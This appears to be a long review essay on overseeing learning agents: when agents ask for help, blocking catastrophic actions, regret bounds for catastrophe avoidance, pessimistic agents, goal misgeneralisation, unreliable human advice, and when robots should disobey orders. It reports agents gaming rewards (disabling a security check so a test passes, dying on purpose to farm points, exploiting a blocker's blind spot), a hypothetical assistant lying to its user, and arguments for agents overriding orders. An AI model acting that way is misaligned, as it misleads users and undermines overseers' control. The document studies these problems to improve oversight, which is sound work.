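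If an agent doesn't notice that it needs help, an instruction to ask when unsure won't make it ask. Lowering the threshold for asking somewhat won't help either, because an agent that wrongly reports a 3% chance of error would ask only if the threshold were below 3%, and it would then also ask in every case where 3% is correct. The overseer needs a reason for review that doesn't depend on the agent's doubts, such as that the action can't be undone.

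If the agent notices a problem but doesn't act on it, the overseer can still use its self-assessment. The software around the agent could pause a task when the agent writes in its reasoning that it is stuck or that an instruction is impossible. It could also require the agent to list its assumptions before submitting its work. Telling the agent how serious an error would be may help too, particularly if the model reasons before it decides. All of this assumes that the agent's reports are honest, which is a separate question.

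An agent's questions are better evidence of whether it needs help than its silence. In HiL-Bench, between 26% and 57% of the models' questions concerned a real gap, which may be acceptable where errors are serious. The same models failed to ask a useful question about 39% to 86% of the gaps. An overseer can therefore let an agent add requests to a list of required checks, but shouldn't let it skip any of those checks because it is confident.

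Checking the decisions an agent makes without asking for help takes a good deal of work. To be 95% confident that the agent errs in fewer than 5% of these cases, the threshold from the example, an overseer would have to review about 60 of them, chosen at random, and find no errors. The overseer would also have to recognise any errors, but most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command.

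## Faster learning and safety as different aims

Whether checking 60 of an agent's decisions is worth the time depends on the overseer's goal. Guidance can make the agent better at future tasks, help it succeed at the current one, or stop it from doing harm.

The best use of an overseer's limited time depends on the aim. Suppose an agent removes inactive customers from a database every month, and the overseer can step in only once. They could explain how the company names its archive files, which hardly matters today but will come up every month. They could supply a missing export setting, without which today's job will fail. Or they could check the deletion command, which is probably correct but would do lasting damage if it were wrong.

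Research on action advising has mostly measured future skill. Torrey and Taylor's learning curves, for example, left out the points students lost during training. That is reasonable in Pac-Man, where a lost game does no damage.

The aims can also conflict. In one of Hoque and colleagues' robot tasks, the rule that best kept the fleet running produced a less successful policy than randomly assigned help did. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a more serious conflict. An agent that learns purely by trial and error can't learn to avoid a disastrous action until it has tried that action or a similar one, and by then the harm may be irreparable.

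### What an agent keeps from a correction

The Pac-Man student learns from each advised move, so the advice keeps helping after the teacher stops. A language-model agent's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour, usually stay fixed while it works. It can use a correction for the rest of the session because the text remains in its input. After that the correction is lost unless someone uses it as training data or saves it in a file that the agent reads at the start of each task.

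Whether an agent remembers explanations affects which corrections are worth making. Suppose the agent makes the same harmless mistake every month. Explaining the mistake in advance takes the overseer five minutes, and repairing it afterwards takes four. If the agent forgets the explanation each time, explaining takes 60 minutes a year and repairing takes 48, so the overseer should repair the mistake. If the agent remembers, a single five-minute explanation replaces 48 minutes of repairs a year.

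A fixed advice budget also makes more sense for an agent that retains what it learns. A teacher can stop advising such an agent once it has learned enough, but an agent that retains nothing will need just as much help with its next thousand tasks.

Robotics researchers have found several ways to give human corrections a lasting effect on a robot's behavior. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system called HIL-SERL, which adds each correction to both the robot's demonstrations and its own experience, and trains on both. Another method, RLIF, penalizes the robot for what it was doing when a person stepped in, so it can learn from the interruption even if the person's correction was clumsy.

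A saved note is less dependable than training, because the agent may overlook it or apply it in the wrong place. An overseer can test whether a correction has lasted by giving the agent similar tasks without help, as Torrey and Taylor did, because success on the corrected task alone doesn't show that it has.

### Harms that the reward leaves out

A teacher who cares about harm needs to know more than the Q-values, because these predict only reward. If H(s, a) is the expected harm that the reward doesn't count, measured on the same scale, the real value of an action is:

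Q(s, a) − H(s, a)

State importance uses only the first term. For example, an agent might earn one point for making a failing software test pass, either by repairing the faulty code or by switching off the security check that makes the test fail. Both actions earn the point, so the gap between their Q-values is zero and the choice looks unimportant, however much damage switching off the check might do. More accurate Q-values would not help, because the existing ones are already correct about the reward. Expected loss calculated from the same Q-values has the same flaw.

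Saunders and colleagues ran experiments with Atari games, including Pong, in which the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. They counted it as a catastrophe whenever the paddle came close to the bottom of the screen, although the game's score gives no reason to avoid that area. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 of these catastrophes. A teacher trained only on the score would have had no reason to advise against them.

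In Road Runner, a game in which the player collects points while running from a coyote, the reward can favour the harmful action. The researchers counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe, but agents often discover that dying at a precise moment lets them repeat part of that level, where they earn more points than they would on the next one. A teacher that had learned this trick from the score could rate the moment as important and advise the student to die.

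Information about such harms therefore has to come from outside the task reward. Developers can add penalties to the reward, but only for harms they anticipate. For other harms, a person can block the agent's actions or show it what a careful person would do.

### Blocking dangerous actions

Saunders and colleagues tested blocking in three games, with two of the researchers as overseers:

1. For about the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.
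2. The researchers used these decisions to train a classifier, called the Blocker, to recognise catastrophic actions.
3. The Blocker took over from the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, and the game ran at full speed.

The agents learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well without causing any catastrophes, which in Space Invaders meant shooting their own defensive barriers. They still died in Road Runner, but at a rate of 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

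An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker failed after 16 million frames, when the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker didn't recognise this as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20. The agent kept trying new actions and repeated whatever earned points, without trying to deceive anyone.

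For comparison, other agents received large penalties for catastrophes but were not blocked. They caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but never stopped completely. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced the continuing catastrophes to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses earlier learning as it continues to train. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. It stopped proposing such actions only when the researchers turned off both its learning and its random choices. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place permanently.

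The human time required was:

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about 4.4 hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per catastrophe. Once the agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, it attempted only about one in every 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The relation B / f applies here too, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes provides fewer examples per hour of watching.

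The catastrophes were also easy to prevent, because a person could recognise each one just before it happened and avert it with a single move. But many of an AI agent's harmful decisions look harmless when it makes them.

Later work has mostly kept people in this role. According to *UniIntervene++*, human operators in such systems generally still have to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper proposes giving these jobs to a second program that learns alongside the robot, with a human ready to take over if safety requires it.

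### A good average can still end in disaster

A death rate of 0.0001 per frame sounds low. It means that the player survives each frame with a probability of 0.9999. If the risk were the same in every frame, the chance of surviving 10,000 frames would be:

0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37

The average result per frame is almost perfect, but the player probably dies. To have a 99% chance of surviving all 10,000 frames, the player could face only about a one-in-a-million risk of dying in each frame.

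Learning theory usually judges an algorithm by its *regret*, the amount by which it does worse than some reference policy. The usual goal is for the average regret per step to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. An algorithm can meet this goal and still be almost certain to cause a disaster. Suppose the risk of disaster is 1/√T at each of T steps. Over a million steps, the risk is only 0.1% per step, but the agent has practically no chance of avoiding disaster for the whole run. As T grows, the risk per step falls, but so does the chance of survival. An agent that has to avoid irreparable harm must therefore keep its total risk low, which a low average per step does not guarantee.

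Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore replace the usual sum of rewards with a product. At each step t, the agent's payoff μ(t) is its probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, assuming that none has happened yet. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is:

μ(1) × μ(2) × … × μ(T)

In this model, payoffs are multiplied, so a single payoff of zero makes the product zero, and no later success can compensate for it. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

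The mentor is a teacher with a fixed policy. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts alone or asks the mentor, who names the action they would take. The agent learns only from these answers and never learns the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows, while the number of questions grows more slowly than T. The agent would then be nearly as safe as the mentor and would ask for help in a shrinking share of steps.

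### What the agent has to assume

An agent can ask rarely only if an answer about one situation helps it in others. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalisation*. If the mentor's action was safe in a similar situation, it is probably safe in the present one as well. More precisely, using the mentor's answer from situation x′ in situation x may change the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most:

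L × distance between x and x′

L is a constant that limits how quickly the risk can change. For example, if L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.02, reusing the earlier answer adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

This assumption rules out sudden jumps in danger between similar situations, so whether it holds depends on how one measures similarity. A database command that deletes one customer may differ by only a few characters from one that deletes them all. Under a measure based on spelling, the two commands are similar, so the assumption fails. A suitable measure has to place them far apart because their effects are so different.

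Plaut and colleagues prove that success is impossible in general, even with local generalisation. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, there are environments in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

An example with invented numbers shows how the proof works. Situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and the agent can't infer which one from other sections. The agent acts for a million steps and may ask 1,000 questions, so it can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it can only guess, and half of its guesses are wrong.

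If L is 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of only 0.000025, because the sections are so narrow. The average risk per step is therefore at least:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.000025 = 0.00001125

Over a million steps, these tiny risks add up to 11.25, which leaves about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. More questions would help, but Plaut and colleagues show that unless the agent asks in a constant share of steps, there is always a harder environment with more sections.

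This is a worst case, and real environments are usually more regular. The agent can escape it if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. Two conditions are each sufficient:

- The class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This is the number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses every situation can force on the best possible learner, even if the learner hears the right answer each time.
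- The class has a finite *VC dimension*, and no opponent can choose the situations exactly. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers.

Suppose a mentor approves refunds below some cut-off that the agent doesn't know. The class of all such policies has a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy refuses a small refund and approves a larger one. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent could keep choosing amounts ever closer to the cut-off. The agent can still learn the cut-off if refund requests are spread out enough that nobody can target the amounts it is still unsure about. In the impossible environment neither condition holds, because the mentor's policy has thousands of unrelated sections and a longer run can have even more.

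When one of the conditions holds, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm works in two parts. The first part compares the possible policies with the mentor's answers to some randomly timed questions, and proposes an action. This limits the number of mistakes. The second part checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar enough situation, and asks if not. This limits the harm of each mistake. If the agent acts alone only within a distance r of such a situation, then:

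total added risk ≤ number of mistakes × L × r

The randomly timed questions are essential. Without them, an agent that only asked in unfamiliar situations could keep making small mistakes in familiar ones.

### Mistakes that change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. The model compares the agent's actions with the mentor's in the same series of situations, and doesn't account for whether the mentor would have reached better ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to environments where an action can permanently determine which states the agent can reach later. In this setting, the agent must also earn reward and is never reset to the start.

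Plaut and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two actions. One leads to "Heaven", where every later step earns a high reward, and the other leads to "Hell", where every step earns a low one. An agent that has never tried either action can't know which is which, and it gets only one attempt. Under some earlier theories, an agent in Hell would still count as successful, because no action available there would do better. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with the mentor's when each starts from the same state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret grows with every step.

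The proof has three stages:

1. It starts with an ordinary learning algorithm that receives the right answer at every step, and adapts it to receive answers only at randomly chosen steps.
2. It adds the rule for asking in unfamiliar states, which turns the result into an algorithm that avoids catastrophe.
3. It shows that this algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Roughly, each payoff now measures how much the agent's action changes the probabilities of the next state, compared with the mentor's action. If these differences stay small in total, the agent reaches similar states to the mentor and its reward can't be much lower.

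In the third stage, the regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the total regret in avoiding catastrophe. The latter shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)), apart from constants and a logarithm. Here n is the number of dimensions, meaning how many numbers it takes to describe a state. Multiplying by T gives:

T × T^(−1/(2n + 2)) = T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

The bound on the number of questions has the same exponent, which is always below 1, so the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, as required.

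This differs from the advice budget in Pac-Man, which stays at 1,000 however long the student plays. A count that grows like √T, for example, would allow 1,000 questions in a million steps and 10,000 in a hundred million. The overseer answers fewer questions per step as time goes on but can never stop answering them entirely. If Plaut and colleagues' agent had a fixed budget for its randomly timed questions, their bound on the damage would grow in proportion to the number of steps.

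The reduction in the overseer's work depends on n. The table sets all constants to one and shows how many questions the bound allows in a million steps.

| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Questions | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 | 32% |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 201/202 | 934,000 | 93% |

With ten dimensions, the agent may ask in more than half of all steps. The share falls over time, but reaching 10% would take 10^22 steps. The 2024 version had a slightly worse exponent, (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), which allows about 720,000 questions for ten dimensions. Describing an AI agent's situation, with its instructions, files and history, would normally take far more than ten numbers.

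The agent needs so many answers because it must have one near every state it might meet. If "near" means within a tenth of the space's length, covering a two-dimensional space takes roughly 100 answers and a ten-dimensional one roughly 10 billion.

The guarantee about reward is even weaker. Its bound also contains a logarithm, and with all other constants set to one, it comes to about 7.4 million for ten dimensions. The reward per step is at most 1, so no agent could lose more than a million in a million steps. The bound is therefore uninformative for a run of that length, although it becomes meaningful for much longer runs.

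These are upper limits, and an agent might do much better in practice. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that a set of examples collected beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions. The algorithm also has to measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a flawless detector of unfamiliar situations. The theorem proves that, under these assumptions, an agent can become both safe and increasingly independent, but an overseer can't use it to set a budget.

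### An agent that assumes the worst

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) uses a large collection of models of how the world might work, rather than a measure of similarity. Each model has a probability, which the agent updates from experience. The agent takes the most probable models that together cover a chosen share β of its total belief, say 95%, and picks the plan whose worst result under these models is best.

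Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so it also has a mentor. The agent uses a randomly drawn world model to estimate how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the action if that estimate beats the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every available plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads earns twice as much, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

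Their main safety result is that, for almost any event that has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. This is because for every model of the world, there is a second model that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No experience can rule out this second model before the event happens. If β is high enough, the agent considers the second model, so any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero.

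Cohen and Hutter's agent relies only on what its mentor does, so nobody has to describe a dangerous event in advance, or even recognise it as dangerous. This is a great advantage over a reward that has to list every harm. Blocking does require someone to recognise that an action is dangerous, and Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves.

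However, the protection is crude, because it applies to good new events as well as bad ones, and only until they first happen. It can also require extreme pessimism. Suppose the agent initially gives the true model a probability of 1% and the darker twin 0.1%. To guarantee a 99% chance that the agent is never the first to cause the event, β would have to be 99.999%.

The two theories have different weaknesses. Plaut and colleagues need a simple class of mentor policies and a good measure of similarity, but they can state how quickly the agent improves. Cohen and Hutter assume much less about the environment, but their performance result holds only in the limit, so it gives no estimate of how many questions the agent will ask. In general, their agent also couldn't carry out the necessary calculations. They compare the agent with the mentor from the agent's current situation, so an agent that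 had already ruined its prospects could count as equal to the mentor, because the mentor couldn't do better from there. Both theories measure the agent against its mentor, so an unsafe mentor weakens the guarantees.

### Asking after the mistake

Plaut and colleagues' agent must recognise an unfamiliar situation before it acts. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents can do this when they have learned the wrong goal.

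*Goal misgeneralisation* means that an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs later. The agent remains competent, so it may pursue the wrong goal effectively. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a hypothetical assistant that schedules meetings and has learned to prefer restaurants. When meeting in a restaurant becomes a health risk, it lies to its user about how well a vaccine works so that the user will still go.

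The experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. In the test it could be anywhere, but the agent still ran to the right and often jumped over the coin. The agent could ask an expert, a second program trained on the test levels, to choose its next move. Trinh and colleagues ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods at equal rates of asking for help.

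In the first method tested, the agent could ask for help when the probabilities it assigned to its possible moves suggested that it was unsure. This always led to better results than no help, even if the agent asked very rarely. But it seldom asked when it met the coin, and usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin and found nothing there.

They then used a program to detect unusual observations, either in the image on the screen or in the agent's internal representation of it. This worked better, particularly with the internal representation. But asking at random did about as well as these methods, and clearly better than those based on the agent's uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking worked because the agent received help throughout the level, including before it reached the coin.

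To find out how much better the timing could be, they trained two further programs on the test levels themselves, which a real overseer couldn't do. Each decided at every step whether the agent or the expert should move. Both achieved much better results than any other method, and even outperformed the expert playing alone. They learned different strategies, however:

- The program that saw the screen asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't.
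- The program that saw only the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of steps with a visible coin and 13.4% without one. It tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

The likely explanation is that the agent's internal representation didn't include the coin. During training, the agent could succeed by running to the right without registering the coin. A level with the coin in a different place then looks familiar to the agent, although a person would notice the difference at once. If Plaut and colleagues' algorithm uses distances calculated from an agent's own representation, it may therefore miss the one difference that matters.

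The experiment also shows that an agent can achieve one of the three aims without the others. Help raised the agent's score on the present level but left its policy unchanged, so it would run past the next coin too. Trinh and colleagues suggest future work in which the agent learns from the expert's moves. Late help was still useful in the game because missing the coin did no further damage, but an agent that asks for help after deleting the wrong customer records can at best limit the damage.

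*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with a larger comparison of 23 methods in 19 environments, including video games, mazes and simulated robot tasks. Before the test, the agent could not practise with the expert or see the new tasks. The score was the reward earned minus a penalty for each step the expert took, averaged over several penalty sizes.

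No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. In ten environments, methods based on the agent's uncertainty did better than the detector of unusual observations, although Trinh and colleagues had found the opposite in CoinRun. An overseer therefore can't rely on a method just because it worked in another task.

There was also a lot of room for improvement, since results improved substantially in ten of the 19 environments when Danesh and colleagues let a program learn the timing in the test environments with the expert present. Such programs did better in 15 environments when they saw the raw observations than when they saw only the agent's internal signals. This supports using a separate program that reads what the agent reads, as long as someone can train it under realistic conditions. The comparison measured only success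 on the present task, not lasting harm, because the experts were programs, using them carried a fixed penalty, and the environments started afresh after each episode.

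## The assumption of a competent teacher

An agent that acts as safely as its mentor can still do damage if the mentor is careless. Most experiments on action advising avoid this problem by using a well-trained program as the teacher. When the teacher is a person, calling them competent involves four separate claims:

- They know the right action.
- They give the same good advice whenever the same situation recurs.
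- They understand the student's situation, including what it will do after the advice.
- They know when to speak.

A person can meet some of these requirements and not others. A database expert may know the right command but notice the problem too late. A manager who can't read the command may be the only person who knows which customers the company wants to keep.

### Why the best player may not be the best teacher

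The 2013 experiments with mismatched pairs had already shown that a weak Pac-Man player can help a stronger one. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas examined what makes a good teacher. They trained six players that differed in how far ahead they looked. Five used a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later points count compared with immediate ones. The sixth used R-Learning, which has no discount factor and values a move by how far the points that follow exceed the player's long-run average.

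Each player played 500 games alone, with these results:

| Player | Average score | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.9 | 3,634 | 0.33 |
| Discount factor 0.05 | 2,754 | 0.44 |
| Discount factor 0.2 | 2,668 | 0.47 |
| Discount factor 0.999 | 2,608 | 0.28 |
| Discount factor 0.6 | 2,585 | 0.48 |
| R-Learning | 2,493 | 0.28 |

The *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average. A low value means the player's scores varied little relative to their average.

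Each player then taught beginners with various discount factors, giving 1,000 pieces of advice, one every four steps. The two most helpful teachers were the R-Learning player, which had the lowest average score, and the player with a discount factor of 0.999. They also had the two lowest coefficients of variation. The player with a discount factor of 0.2 scored higher than either of them, but its students with the same discount factor did significantly worse than students without a teacher.

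Steadiness may matter because the student makes its own moves between pieces of advice. A teacher can earn a high average score from long, risky manoeuvres that work only if it completes them. A student that receives one move of such a manoeuvre takes the risk without completing the rest. Fachantidis and colleagues give the example of a person who plays Pac-Man trying only to survive from moment to moment, and who receives an occasional hint from a far-sighted program. The hint may be a poor move for the person even if it is the best move for the program.

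A second test gives weaker support to the coefficient of variation. Fachantidis and colleagues trained 30 teachers with identical settings, but the teachers learned different policies by chance. Teachers with a lower coefficient of variation tended to have better students (a correlation of −0.3), as did teachers with a higher average score (a correlation of 0.3, which narrowly missed statistical significance). The correlations are equally strong, and the coefficient is calculated partly from the average, so this test doesn't show that the coefficient predicts teaching ability better than the average does. A correlation of 0.3 also leaves about 90% of the variation in teaching results unexplained. A company choosing between two overseers would do better to compare how well agents perform after each one's advice.

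The teacher also has to consider what the student can perceive. If a student can't tell two states apart, it can't learn to act differently in them, however often the teacher advises it. Fachantidis and colleagues conclude that the ideal teacher would be the student itself after it had finished learning, because it would recommend only what the student can keep doing. With an AI agent, the teacher is often the one who perceives less, since the agent has read every file and its overseer sees only a summary.

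### What people get wrong

Even people who know the right action don't always communicate it. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 20 university students taught a program to drive the car in Mountain Car. The researchers first explained that the solution is to keep accelerating in the direction the car is already moving. Ten students then recommended a direction for the next step, while the other ten judged whether the program's last choice was right. Both groups had about half a second per step.

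The recommendations were almost twice as accurate as the judgements, and the researchers suspect that delay was the main reason. A recommendation of "left" that comes one step late is usually still right, because the best direction rarely changes between steps. But a late judgement of "wrong" applies to a different choice, because an untrained program acts almost at random. The recommendations were least accurate where the best direction switches, which also suggests that the errors came from delay rather than ignorance. The judges were also lenient, with 66% of their verdicts positive on average, although some of that may reflect improvement in the program.

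An agent that waits for approval gives its overseer time to think. Delay becomes a problem again when someone watches a running agent and types "that's wrong" after the agent has moved on to another file. Naming the file and saying what the agent should do with it is safer.

Mistakes do more harm when the student keeps the advice. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021), people gave general rules instead of advice about single states. The rules helped the student about as much and required far fewer interactions. But a wrong rule misleads the student in every state it covers, so the method gradually reduces the student's reliance on old advice unless the person gives new advice. Notes that an AI agent reads at the start of each task don't lose influence over time, so someone has to review them or give them an expiry date.

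People can also be reliable about one part of a task and wrong about another. Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, asked 28 people to advise a robot that sorted objects into boxes. In the first experiment, the correct box depended on an object's weight, which only the robot could measure, but the objects and boxes had matching colours, which encouraged people to sort by colour. Participants made more errors when choosing a box than when telling the robot to approach or grasp an object.

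The researchers created this misunderstanding on purpose, so the error rate is weak evidence of how often people give bad advice in ordinary work. The pattern of errors is more informative because it shows that, with a single reliability score for each person, a robot would trust their choice of box too much or their advice on grasping too little.

### Detecting bad advice

One remedy is for the student to trust itself more as it gains experience, an approach that Scherf and colleagues attribute to earlier work including Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*. This treats all states alike, so the student comes to doubt the good advice along with the bad. Scherf and colleagues instead calculated trust separately for each state, from three scores between 0 and 1:

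- *Consistency* depends on how often the person's recent advice in that state named the same action. If the share is x, the score is 2x − 1, with a minimum of zero. Eight out of ten gives 0.6, and five out of ten gives zero.
- *Hindsight* compares the best total reward the robot has earned after this advice with the best it has earned after other advice.
- *Behaviour* measures signs of hesitation, such as a slow response.

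The robot uses the lowest of the three as its level of trust. The lower the trust, the more likely it is to reject the advice and follow its own policy.

Scherf and colleagues first tested the method in a small simulated grid, with a teacher who was wrong in only one state. When the wrong advice varied, the consistency and hindsight scores helped the student learn faster than it did alone. When the teacher repeated the same wrong move, the scores worked no better than growing self-confidence, and the student learned more slowly with either approach than without a teacher. A repeated error looks reliable, and a student that keeps following the advice has few chances to discover something better.

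Adding signs of hesitation solved this problem in the simulation, where the teacher nearly always hesitated when wrong. When the teacher gave half of its wrong advice confidently, the student again learned more slowly than it would have alone.

The real participants were often confident when they were wrong. When they received no feedback on their sorting, they gave advice about sorting faster than other advice (a median of 1.60 seconds, compared with 1.81), although the sorting advice contained more errors. They did hesitate when they had reason to doubt themselves. In another experiment, where they sorted objects by estimated weight, they took 2.56 seconds for unfamiliar objects and 1.17 seconds for familiar ones. Facial movements did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice. Response time is even harder to interpret when a person is approving an agent's commands, because a quick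 answer may mean that they are sure or that they haven't read the command.

With the recorded advice from the colour experiment, the robot did learn faster using consistency and hindsight than it did using growing self-confidence or no advice. The robot in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, uses hindsight similarly, learning from later rewards whether to keep, reverse or discard a person's judgement of an action. But both approaches require the same situation to recur and the reward to reveal the mistake. An overseer may decide only once whether to delete a customer database, and the damage may not appear in any reward.

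### When obedience costs more than it saves

If a person's orders are sometimes wrong, an agent might do better by working out what the person wants and acting on that. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analysed this in a model where a human gives a robot an order at every step and the robot can follow it or not. Both want the same outcome, but only the human knows which outcomes are good, so the robot has to infer this from the orders. The human makes random mistakes but orders good actions more often than bad ones.

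Milli and colleagues define the robot's *autonomy advantage* as:

average reward of the robot's choice − average reward of the ordered action

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot's advantage is never negative, and is positive unless the human always gives the best order. This robot treats each order as evidence about the human's preferences. After many sensible orders, an order that conflicts with the rest is likely to be a slip, and the robot can ignore it. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the human wants.

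This result assumes that the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of these things could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included all of them, plus some irrelevant ones, still gained from its independence and was more obedient than a robot with the correct model.

Suppose a purchasing agent compares suppliers only by price and delivery time. Its overseer orders from a slower, more expensive supplier because it protects customer data. No weighting of price and delivery time could explain the order, so the agent treats it as a mistake and overrides it. The overseer is right, and the order looks irrational only because the agent's model omits data protection.

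Even occasional gaps of this kind can cancel the benefit of disobedience. In an invented case, a human gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each wrong action costs 20. Always obeying then costs an average of 2 per order. An agent that infers the human's preferences chooses wrongly only 5% of the time and loses an average of 1. But if a share m of the orders depend on something missing from its model, and it always gets these wrong, its average loss becomes:

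20 × m + 1 × (1 − m)

This exceeds 2 when m is above 1/19, or about 5%. At 10%, the agent loses 2.9 per order and would have done better to obey.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model is missing considerations. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulation, and checks how many of them its model could explain if each were the first order it had received. If the model can explain nearly all of them, the robot begins to rely on its own judgement. Otherwise it keeps obeying. In the simulation, this improved the results of robots whose models were missing considerations and did no harm to the others. But ten orders will reveal only a gap that affects many decisions. An agent could buy office supplies for months before it has to make a purchase where data protection matters.

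Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. Two simplifications strengthen the case for this caution. In the model, each decision is independent of the next, so a mistaken act of disobedience does no lasting harm. The modelled human's mistakes are also random, whereas the people in the sorting experiment shared a false belief. A robot that inferred preferences from their advice might conclude that they wanted the objects sorted by colour.

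An AI agent can also explain why it thinks an order is wrong and wait for confirmation, an option the model leaves out. If the order was a mistake, the overseer will probably notice, and if it was based on something the agent didn't know, the overseer can say so. This takes some of the overseer's time, so it suits orders where wrongly obeying and wrongly disobeying would both do serious harm.

### When the agent knows more than its overseer

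A human teacher's competence depends on the agent, because a more capable agent changes what the teacher can usefully say. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that human supervision is hard to scale when an agent works faster than a person can review or outside that person's expertise. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes research by Engels and colleagues (2025) on how the chance of successful oversight varies with the capability gap between the overseer and the model. If a company replaces its agent with a stronger one, the same overseer may become less competent at the job.

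Advice on a single action may be useless, or worse, when the overseer can't follow the agent's plan. For example, an agent moving a customer database to a new server proposes to block all changes to the old database before it copies the data. The overseer sees a command that will stop customers from placing orders and tells the agent to leave the database open. The agent obeys, and any orders that arrive during the copying are missing from the new server. The overseer's approach could also have worked, since there are ways to copy a live database, but the rest of the agent's plan depended on blocking changes.

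The overseer could have left the choice of command to the agent and said only that customers must be able to order during business hours and that no order may disappear. The agent could then have changed the whole plan, perhaps by working at night. A person can set limits on the outcome without knowing how to achieve it. They may also know things the agent can't find out, such as which customers are in a dispute with the company.

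Some decisions are also the person's to make. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes two roles for the human in formal work on supervising AI systems. In some earlier analyses, the human's judgements define what is correct. In the paper's own setting, the human checks a claim that is true or false whatever they think, and may check it badly. An overseer of an AI agent often has both roles. If a shop owner decides to give a customer a refund outside the usual rules, the refund isn't wrong just because the agent knows more about accounting. If the same owner says a command will delete only test data, they may be mistaken, and if so the agent should tell them.

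When the human's role is to check claims, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets separate limits on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose a correctly performed check passes a false claim 20% of the time, and the person makes a mistake in 10% of checks. The chance that a false claim passes one check is then at most 30%, and the chance that it passes three independent checks is at most 0.3³, or 2.7%. But someone who misunderstands the system may make the same mistake all three times, in which case the extra checks add little. Better instructions would reduce the person's 10% error rate, but reducing the 20% requires a better check.

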